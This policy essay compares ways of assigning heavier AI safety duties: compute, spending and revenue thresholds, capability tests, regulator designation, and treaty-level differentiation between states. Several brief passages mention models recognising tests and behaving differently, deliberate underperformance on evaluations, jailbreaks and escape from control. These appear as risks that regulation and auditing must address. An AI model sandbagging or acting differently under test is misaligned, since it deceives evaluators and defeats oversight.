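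Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute that defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means work on models that are trained on large and varied data and that the developer intends, or can expect, to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at about the level of human reasoning or above. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the wording as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

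They expect such a threshold to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The list of companies is plausibly that stable, but the dollar figure probably isn't. The growth rates that Erben and colleagues report for training compute and its price imply that the cost of a notable training run grew about 3- to 3.7-fold a year. At that pace, costs rise tenfold in 21 to 25 months, compared with 17 to 20 months for compute. The comparison is rough because research budgets also include salaries, which probably grow more slowly. Still, if a legislature set the threshold at $1 billion and never raised it, many more companies would soon exceed it.

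### California's two tests

California first tried to fix its compute threshold by adding a cost condition. Critics of SB 1047 objected that as computing got cheaper, the 10^26 threshold would cover far more than the leading models. Legislators responded by limiting the bill to models that also cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. The bill would have imposed some duties before training began, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

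At the 2024 price that Erben and colleagues cite, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so the cost condition was the stricter of the two from the start. The same $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and, if prices kept falling at the same rate, would buy about 3.5 × 10^26 in 2027. The cost test worked like a compute threshold that rises 35 per cent a year, much more slowly than training runs grow. It also applied to each model separately, so a company with ten models that cost $90 million each would have had no obligations.

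SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025 after the veto of SB 1047, classifies developers first by the compute used to train a model and then by company revenue. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

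New York adopted the same two definitions only after amending its law. Governor Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The original defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models, according to law-firm commentary on JD Supra. The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

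The table lists the main duties under SB 53 and under the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions | Both states | Both states |
| Report critical safety incidents | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours | Same |
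| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Both states | Both states |
| Not punish or silence safety staff who report grave dangers | California | California |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Both states |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | No | Both states |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Both states |
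| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers inside the company | No | California |
| File a statement of ownership and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | New York |

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. In its safety framework, the company must explain, among other things, how it tests for such risks, protects unreleased models from theft, and decides whether to release a model.

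In both states, only large frontier developers face the attorney general's civil penalties for breaking these rules. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but owes no fine under those provisions. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company or corporate group above the $500 million line. New York requires large developers to share the cost of the office that supervises them, which eases the kind of staffing problem the EU faces, though each company will pay more if few qualify. That requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

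Both statutes impose heavier duties on larger companies, but most of the duties apply to frontier models. A large developer's framework must cover its models above 10^26 FLOP, but the developer need not publish anything about a model like o1-mini. California's protections for safety staff go further, because they cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. Both states also require developers to report on each new or "substantially modified" model, so the laws depend on a definition that Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. Large developers explain in their frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial.

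### Reviews of the definitions and federal bills

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. It must consider whether a company can tell before training which tier it will be in, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. The department can only recommend changes to the Legislature, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. New York's office must publish an annual report from January 2028, including any changes it recommends to the law.

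Congress may replace both statutes before those reviews have much effect. In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The draft defined large frontier developers by the same $500 million in revenue as California, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two upper tiers based mainly on spending over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million. A very large one has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion, and must also hire a licensed outside body to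 assess its safety work continuously.

The bill would let a federal official raise these thresholds but not lower them. It would also forbid states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois statute as examples of the laws this clause targets. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026). In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. Neither measure had become law by the middle of that month, so federal law had not displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. SB 53 would automatically stop applying wherever federal law pre-empted it.

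### A laboratory with money and few customers

California and New York measure revenue, while Ball and Ramakrishnan would measure spending. The choice matters most for a laboratory that raises a lot of money before it sells anything. Suppose a laboratory opens in January 2026 with $6 billion from investors, none of whom controls it. It spends $1.2 billion on research that year, at an even rate. In October it starts training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which costs about $115 million if the 2024 price is adjusted for two years of decline. Training ends in December, and the model goes on sale on 1 March 2027. Sales bring in $8 million a month for the rest of 2027, and revenue for 2028 reaches $700 million.

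The next table gives the date on which the heavier duties would start under each trigger, if each had been in force throughout.

| Trigger | Heavier duties start | What sets them off |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | January 2026 | The research budget for the year |
| Compute alone, at 10^26 FLOP | October 2026 | The start of training |
| SB 1047, compute and training cost | October 2026 | The start of training |
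| RAISE Act as first signed | December 2026 | A finished model and $100 million spent on compute |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | October 2027 | Total revenue above $50 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | January 2029 | Revenue in the previous calendar year above $500 million |

Under the two existing state laws, the laboratory would sell one of the leading models for 22 months before it needed a safety framework. During that time, it would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but the attorney general could not fine it for failing to do so. The FRONTIER Act would shorten the wait to seven months, plus the 90 days it allows a newly large developer to publish its framework. The laboratory would meet the bill's spending test before release, but it would not count as a large developer until its revenue from customers also reached the bill's minimum.

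If the laboratory never sold the model and used it only for its own research, its revenue might never reach $500 million. It would then never have to give the state an assessment of the risks of internal use, even though that use would be the main source of danger. Exempting a company with $6 billion in the bank fits poorly with SB 53, which directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition of "large frontier developer" aimed at "well-resourced" developers.

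Revenue has practical advantages. Companies already report it to tax authorities, and it gives some indication of whether a firm can pay for compliance from its own earnings. Spending reveals the laboratory's ambitions three years earlier, but the regulator would have to obtain a private company's budget and decide which parts count as research on general-purpose models. The "plans to spend" clause is weaker still as evidence, because a company can revise its plans at any time.

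### Affiliates, harmless work and small developers

A company might try to stay below a spending or revenue threshold by splitting into several firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Bank regulators look for common control, for instance, and labour law can treat several linked businesses as one employer. They add that so few companies develop frontier AI that a sham division would be easy to spot. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act add together the finances of affiliates, meaning companies that control one another or share an owner who controls them. It is uncertain how broadly this definition applies. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that affiliates might include major investors. If an investor with large revenues controlled the laboratory in the example,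 the laboratory would be a large frontier developer from the start of training. The evidence on how much companies restructure to avoid size rules comes from other fields.

Size tests can also catch large companies whose work is harmless. A carmaker might spend $2 billion a year on driving software, and a bank might earn far more than $500 million while using a chatbot that someone else built. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition excludes the carmaker because it covers only research aimed at general-purpose models, though lawyers could argue for years over its reference to human-level reasoning. The state laws exclude both companies through their compute threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York.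 A large retailer that trained a shopping assistant with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP would still owe every upper-tier duty. It could afford to comply, but officials would spend time reading its risk assessments.

The compute threshold exempts the carmaker and the bank, but it also brings back the weakness that motivated Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. A rich company that trained every model with less than 10^26 FLOP would have no duties under SB 53, however capable those models were.

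The hardest case for an entity-based rule is a small company with a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if models well behind the leading ones become able to help people build biological weapons. In that case, they would keep the entity-based rules for the largest developers, whose newest systems would still carry their own risks, and invest heavily in protecting infrastructure from misuse. For the remaining models, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer." A second entity-based law might work if only a few smaller firms made such models, but they doubt that the number would stay small.

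California's Legislature acknowledged the same gap in SB 53's findings, accepting that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. New York's original law partly addressed it by covering some models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. According to JD Supra, these models were covered if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amended definition of a frontier model includes only the 10^26 compute threshold.

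## The case for moving up on demonstrated capability or an authority's decision

A cheap distilled model from a small company can fall below both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A rule based on what models can do would still cover it if it had dangerous capabilities. Legislators worry about models that can help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Supporters of this approach see compute and research budgets only as ways to guess whether a model can do such things. They would therefore start the heavier duties when a model can do them, or when an informed authority concludes that it probably can.

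Rival states may also find such a rule easier to accept. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that duties defined by capability apply in the same way to American, Chinese, European and open models, so competitors can negotiate them.

In *Risk Tiers*, a memo on a meeting of experts in Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) would ideally sort systems by expected harm. A dangerous ability leads to harm only if somebody wants to use it, has the other skills required and gets past the safeguards. In their illustration, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable. An unchanged model could then move up a tier if a skilled terrorist group appeared or someone found a new jailbreak, a way around the model's refusals. But Caputo and colleagues accept that the severity of some harms, including loss of control over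 AI, is very hard to estimate. Capability tests are simpler to run, and most existing schemes rely on them.

One objection is that nobody can test a model before it exists, while some duties, such as protecting it from theft, should apply during training. Caputo and colleagues answer that developers should classify a system repeatedly. Before training, a forecast based on compute and data would put the system in a preliminary tier, and protection against theft would start at once. Tests during training, after training and after later improvements would then replace the forecast and confirm or change the tier.

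### Capability levels in a developer's own policy

AI companies wrote the first capability triggers for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. The version in force in May 2025 grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and defended the models against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 called for defences that could withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

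According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model needed the higher level if it reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below one. This rule partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. If an untested model goes into the higher tier by default, the developer has to test it to qualify for the lower one, but still has a reason not to test it thoroughly.

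California's SB 53 builds on such policies. It requires a large frontier developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets the developer choose them.

### Anthropic's decisions from May 2025 to November 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without establishing that the model needed it. The tests in the model's *System card* included trials of how much it helped people to acquire biological weapons, probing by experts, virology tasks and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders. After these tests, the company could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help ASL-3 was meant to guard against. Under Anthropic's policy, the final decision belonged to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was also an employee.

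To move up, Anthropic added classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. These used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems, since a thief would have to move a very large file to steal the model. The company had time to prepare because it had expected to need these protections soon. When it cleared its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it warned that later models might require more protection. It also reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

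By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with making known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

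Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reached the same pair of conclusions. Its conclusion on CB-2 rested largely on a comparison with a slightly earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. These weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to stand in for scarce human experts. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), outside evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release, but Anthropic decided the classification itself.

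Claude Mythos 5.2 was released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the reports written with Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

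Anthropic's measure of time saved nearly doubled between September and November, while the feasibility scores stayed low. The decision depends on which measure gets more weight, and Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much higher a number would have triggered the threshold. He agrees with the outcome because he thinks such a modest improvement is unlikely to have made the difference, but he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model that did.

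### Who holds the definition

Anthropic can also change what its thresholds mean. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the weapons threshold now covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it could help. A month later, Anthropic kept Opus 5.5 below CB-2 on the grounds that the model could not easily substitute for that expertise. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons for the revision. But a company that both writes and applies the definition can change it just as its models approach the threshold, and outsiders have to take its reasons on trust.

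The other revised threshold is numerical but leaves just as much room for dispute. In September Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate, published days before his November review, that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9-fold and possibly as much as threefold. He thinks Mythos 5.2 should have triggered the threshold. If the threshold is a factor of two, the central estimate is just below it and the upper estimate well above, so whether it has been crossed depends on how much uncertainty the decision-maker will accept.

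Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 eases some of the worry about self-assessment. The company added protections in response to both thresholds for the model, although it judged that the model had met only one, according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay proposes formal warning levels between the two thresholds, to track how many obstacles to making a weapon a model removes. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company releases the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical or security research must apply for Mythos. A regulator could likewise attach duties to each form of release.

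Voluntary caution is still a weak basis for a legal tier. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most capable systems, which have the highest commercial stakes and risks. They want governments and the public to decide how much risk is acceptable, and outside auditors to check how companies assess it, though they warn that companies may capture the auditors too.

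### Allowing for error in the tests

A capability test normally shows the least that a model can do. A better prompt, a new software tool or more computation per answer may bring out an ability that the testers missed. A model can also be weak in most of biology but strong in the one step that an attacker cannot manage alone. In its assessment of whether its models might act against its wishes, Anthropic lists as a limitation that they may recognise tests more often than it believes. Test results are less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

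Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers, so that a system graduates before its measured score reaches the threshold. The buffer should match the likely error of the test and grow in the higher tiers. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 50, and repeated tests of the same model vary around its true ability with a standard deviation of 5. With no buffer, a model whose true ability is exactly 50 would stay out of the upper tier half the time. Lowering the legal trigger by 1.645 standard deviations, to about 42, would reduce that to 5 per cent of the time. But a model with a true ability of 42, well short of dangerous, would then graduate half the time. A better test, with a standard deviation of 2.5, would allow a trigger of about 46 for the same protection.

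This calculation assumes that the errors are as likely to be too high as too low. Because tests tend to miss abilities, a regulator would need a larger buffer than the scatter of the results suggests, and nobody can say with confidence how much larger. The reliance on expert judges adds to the difficulty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises the issue that the assessment depends on labour-intensive human evaluations, and says the newest automated test for CB-2 known to MCNAIR dates from May 2026. The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, a summary of the tests on an earlier model.

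### Designation and rebuttal in the EU

If tests need this much interpretation, it matters who interprets them, and the AI Act gives the final decision to the European Commission. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model having high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will have them. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

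The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the compute threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that the Act created. It must have regard to seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or substitutes such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
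- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the criterion on benchmarks and evaluations directly measures what a model can do. The annex gives no weights or pass marks, and the Act lets the Commission designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models. In principle, the Commission could therefore move up a popular model with middling test results. It could also move up a small model with alarming results, the kind that critics say compute thresholds miss. It probably couldn't designate a narrow drug-design program like MegaSyn,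 however dangerous, because its power covers only general-purpose models.

A provider above the compute threshold can submit arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider has to prove this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier. A natural candidate would be a model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that scores far below the leading models. As the leading models improve, more providers will be able to make this case, and unless the Commission raises the threshold, an office with a few dozen technical staff would have to answer each of them individually.

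The Commission does not appear to have made a public decision under either power. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information only in August 2026, so there is no record yet of how much evidence the Commission requires for a designation or a rebuttal.

### How regulators score the largest banks

Bank regulators have more experience combining numbers with judgement. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets common banking standards, devised a method for identifying global systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, publishes a list of these banks each November, and the banks on it must hold extra capital.

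Each bank's score is a weighted average of its shares of worldwide totals:

S = 10,000 × Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ / Xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the bank's figure for indicator i, Xᵢ is the total for a sample of the world's largest banks, and wᵢ is the indicator's weight. The 13 indicators fall into five categories, each weighted at 20 per cent. The table shows an invented bank.

| Category | Example of an indicator | Bank's share of the total |
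|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 3% |
| Interconnectedness | Money owed to it by other financial firms | 2% |
| Substitutability | Payments it processes | 4% |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives | 1% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on foreign borrowers | 2.5% |

The average share is 2.5 per cent, which gives a score of 250. Banks that score at least 130 go on the list. A score from 130 to 229 requires extra capital equal to 1 per cent of the bank's risk-weighted assets, and 230 to 329 requires 1.5 per cent, so this bank must hold an extra 1.5 per cent. Higher bands require more. The bands spread the cost over several steps, but banks still have reason to trim their figures at the end of the year, when supervisors measure them. Because the score uses shares, it stays the same if every bank grows at the same rate. A relative line for AI models works in much the same way.

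Supervisors can override the score in either direction and add a bank that scores below the cut-off. The Basel Committee expects them to do so only in exceptional cases and to support the decision with evidence. The formula settles most cases, so there are few arguments.

Stauffacher uses this as the template for a treaty on extreme AI risks. The treaty would cover systems above a compute threshold, set between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, that also show capability well beyond the prior state of the art. A United Nations scientific panel would review the threshold on a fixed schedule. Under the banking method, a high score in one category can make up for a low score in another, but a model under Stauffacher's proposal must meet both conditions. A small but dangerous model would therefore escape, and so might a second company's model that only matched the leader. This suits his aim of a treaty narrow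 enough for most states to sign, but it gives up the main advantage of measuring capability. A closer copy of the banking score would let an alarming test result outweigh low compute, but it would need figures as comparable as those in banks' accounts, and AI test results are far less comparable.

### MetLife's challenge to its designation

American regulators relied more on judgement for financial companies other than banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators under the Treasury Secretary, place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision. The council must find that the company's distress or activities could threaten the financial stability of the United States, and two-thirds of its voting members, including the Secretary, must agree. At first it screened for companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and exceeded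 one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. It then studied the remaining companies one by one. It designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and the insurer MetLife in December 2014.

MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. The council's guidance had committed it to assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and considered only the consequences, without explaining the change. It also refused to weigh what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, and by that October the other three companies had also left the tier. The council added a likelihood test and a cost-benefit test to its guidance in 2019, then removed both in 2023.

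An authority that designates AI models would likewise have to decide whether to consider only how much damage a model's misuse would cause or also how likely misuse is, which is much harder to prove in court. MetLife's case suggests that the authority should publish its choice and keep to it.

Delay is an equally serious problem. MetLife entered the last stage of review in July 2013, the council designated it 17 months later, and the court ruled 15 months after that. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic made CB-2 judgements on at least four models, so a model would be obsolete before a review as slow as MetLife's ended.

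A numerical presumption can shorten a dispute over designation. In September 2023, the European Commission designated ByteDance, TikTok's owner, as a "gatekeeper" with extra duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act. ByteDance had crossed the law's numerical thresholds and tried to rebut the resulting presumption. The EU's General Court refused to suspend the designation during the case and dismissed the challenge in July 2024, ten months after the designation. ByteDance bore the burden of proof, as does an AI provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. For a model below that threshold, the Commission would have to make the case itself, so those designations are likely to be slower and easier to challenge.

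### Duties that rise continuously with capability

Much of the pressure on tests and designations exists because a developer's duties all change at a single threshold. If duties rose gradually with capability, a small error in measurement would cause only a small error in the duties. Few people have worked out such a scheme. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes close. It proposes requiring frontier companies to devote minimum shares of their computing power to serving outside customers and to safety research that they publish, for example 70 and 25 per cent respectively. The government would measure the capability of all the companies' models, including unreleased ones, to check whether the minimums were working, and would adjust the minimums accordingly.

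The proposal contains no formula and concerns industry-wide minimums, but a regulator could apply a simple version to individual companies by combining many test results into one index. A company whose best model scored 150 or less would have to devote 5 per cent of its compute to safety research. That share would rise by half a percentage point for each further point on the index, up to 25 per cent at a score of 190. A company at 160 would therefore owe 10 per cent, and if the test were wrong by 4 points, its share would be 2 percentage points too high or too low. Under a single threshold at 170, where the share jumped from 5 to 25 per cent, the same error could change the requirement for a company near the threshold by 20 percentage points.

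The gradual rule gives nearly every company a small incentive to look less capable, whereas a single threshold gives one only to companies near it. AI Futures Project expects companies to act on that incentive, for instance by making models underperform on purpose in tests of AI research. It thinks auditors could usually detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden abilities, and by using AI to search the company's research for signs that models were trained to underperform. Keeping some of the tests private would also help.

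In the long run, AI Futures Project would prefer to cap risk itself. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep a weighted average of their estimates below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. This would reward a company for making a capable system safer, which a capability index cannot do. It could also put more of the delay at high levels of capability, where the group thinks extra time is most valuable because systems are both more dangerous and more useful for safety research. A quota set at a constant share of compute slows development mostly at lower levels. But the group concedes that companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and that a government could use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to prove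 than abuse of a compute quota.

Continuous scaling also suits some duties better than others. A regulator can vary the share of compute for safety research, the depth of an audit or the number of tests, but a company either reports an accident or doesn't. A single index would give a low score and light duties to a model that is mediocre at most tasks but excellent at virology, so a legislator would need a separate scale for each danger. For novel biological weapons, even the company that runs the tests has not published the score at which its own safeguards would change.

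## Whether a state's duties should follow its development or its AI capacity

Some proposals for an AI safety treaty would scale a state's duties to its level of development, as climate and trade agreements do. A country would then move up a tier as it became richer and better governed. Other proposals would attach duties to powerful AI systems, so that a state owes more once a developer on its territory builds one, whatever the country's income. A poor country could then move up soon if a large enough training run took place within its borders, while a rich country that never hosted one would not move up.

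### Scaling duties to development

The clearest statement of the development-based view is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The conference released it at its Wuzhen summit on 8 November 2025 (China Daily, 2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and the contributors included Chinese AI companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax.

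The report recommends dividing responsibilities among countries according to their development level, technological capacity and governance foundation (presumably their laws, regulators and trained staff). It cites two precedents: the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, and the World Trade Organization's special and differential treatment of developing countries. It doesn't say how to measure the three criteria or what to do when they conflict.

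The case for lighter duties is mainly about fairness. The first countries to write standards and design evaluation methods raise the cost of compliance for those that arrive later, and few countries have helped write them. Of the United Nations' 193 members, 7 took part in all seven of the major AI governance initiatives that the report counts, and 118 took part in none. Most of those 118 belong to the Global South, a loose term for developing countries. In a summary of a later report, the World Internet Conference (2026) describes most developing countries as "rule-takers". Developing countries also have less money to spend on compliance. Relative to income per head, AI chips cost African countries 10 to 30 times as much as they cost developed ones.

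These facts support two remedies. Exclusion from rule-making is a reason to give countries a voice, and the report proposes doing so through hearings on major decisions. Only the shortage of money and staff is a reason for lighter duties, because a country may lack the means to carry out even a rule it helped write. Lighter duties for states would leave many companies' costs unchanged. A Kenyan company that sells a general-purpose model in the European Union has to comply with the AI Act, even if a treaty places few duties on Kenya.

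### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The climate principle dates from the Rio Declaration of 1992. It holds that all states share a duty to protect the environment but owe different amounts, and that developed countries accept a special responsibility because of the pressure they put on the environment and the technology and money they command. As Rajamani (2026) traces in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, states have disagreed ever since about whether the differences should depend on a country's contribution to the harm, its capabilities, its vulnerability, or some combination. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice took into account historical and current emissions, capabilities, and national circumstances.

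Of these bases, capability carries over to AI most easily, since a country with no AI specialists can hardly evaluate a model. Past contribution fits less well. Carbon dioxide emitted in 1950 still warms the planet, while a model trained in 2020 adds little to the danger of one trained today, except through the knowledge it spread. Vulnerability matters too, because a country with weak hospitals and poorly protected computers would suffer most from misuse. This gives other countries a reason to help it, but it hardly justifies the country supervising its own developers less.

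A related argument comes from human-rights law. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that international law has come to tie duties to capabilities, because poorer states cannot provide health care or social security to the same extent as rich ones. Stopping a company from training a dangerous model costs less than providing those services, though it still requires inspectors and courts. The International Court of Justice has nonetheless scaled one duty to prevent harm, holding that the standard of care for preventing environmental damage depends on the means at each state's disposal and is more demanding for developed states. Two of its judges warned that differentiation was not a "get-out-of-jail card".

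The comparison with climate is weakest on exemptions. Emissions add up, so a treaty can excuse small emitters and still cover nearly all of the problem. According to figures that Rajamani quotes from the court, the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019. The worst AI risks don't add up like this, because a single model that escapes control or helps someone release a pathogen could harm every country. The World Internet Conference's report acknowledges that a regulatory gap in one country could become a global risk. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest plank.

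Climate law also has no working rule for graduation. The 1992 climate convention listed developed countries in an annex and treated the rest as developing. The list roughly matched the membership of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development at the time, but countries put themselves on it without set criteria. The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped the lists and left countries free to identify themselves as developed or developing.

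The court tried to make these categories less rigid. It said that a state's status "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances, and it described a spectrum with developed states at one end and the least developed at the other. Between them it placed states that have progressed considerably since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to act. Judge Xue counted 110 countries in that middle group, compared with 40 developed and 44 least developed, and objected that no credible criteria defined it. Rajamani agrees but adds that no such criteria define the other categories either. An AI treaty that borrowed the principle would therefore have to create its own rule for when a state moves up a tier.

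### A narrow core and a bargain over access

Stauffacher would not classify countries. His proposal for the ICT4Peace Foundation, published in July 2026, limits binding rules to the few systems that both exceed a compute threshold, somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, and meet a capability test. For other systems, states would cooperate voluntarily on evaluation methods and incident reports. They would keep full control over how companies deploy AI, what content they allow and which industries they support.

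Stauffacher argues that this limits no country's development in any meaningful way, because it only requires states to avoid outcomes that would endanger everyone. A country with no prospect of reaching 10^26 FLOP can easily accept that argument, but a country trying to catch up would find it harder to accept, since the heavier duties would start to apply at about the time its developers became competitive.

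Stauffacher expects that objection, and thinks most states will refuse any treaty that looks like the leaders "pulling up the ladder behind them". He proposes that states accept duties in exchange for access to technology, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired limits on weapons with a promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Richer countries would help others adapt open models to local languages and needs, pay for regional computing centres, and fund open models that anyone can build on. His example is Apertus, a Swiss model with published parameters, data and training methods. He also warns that much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers never properly kept their side of the earlier bargain, so the help would have to be funded and arrive early.

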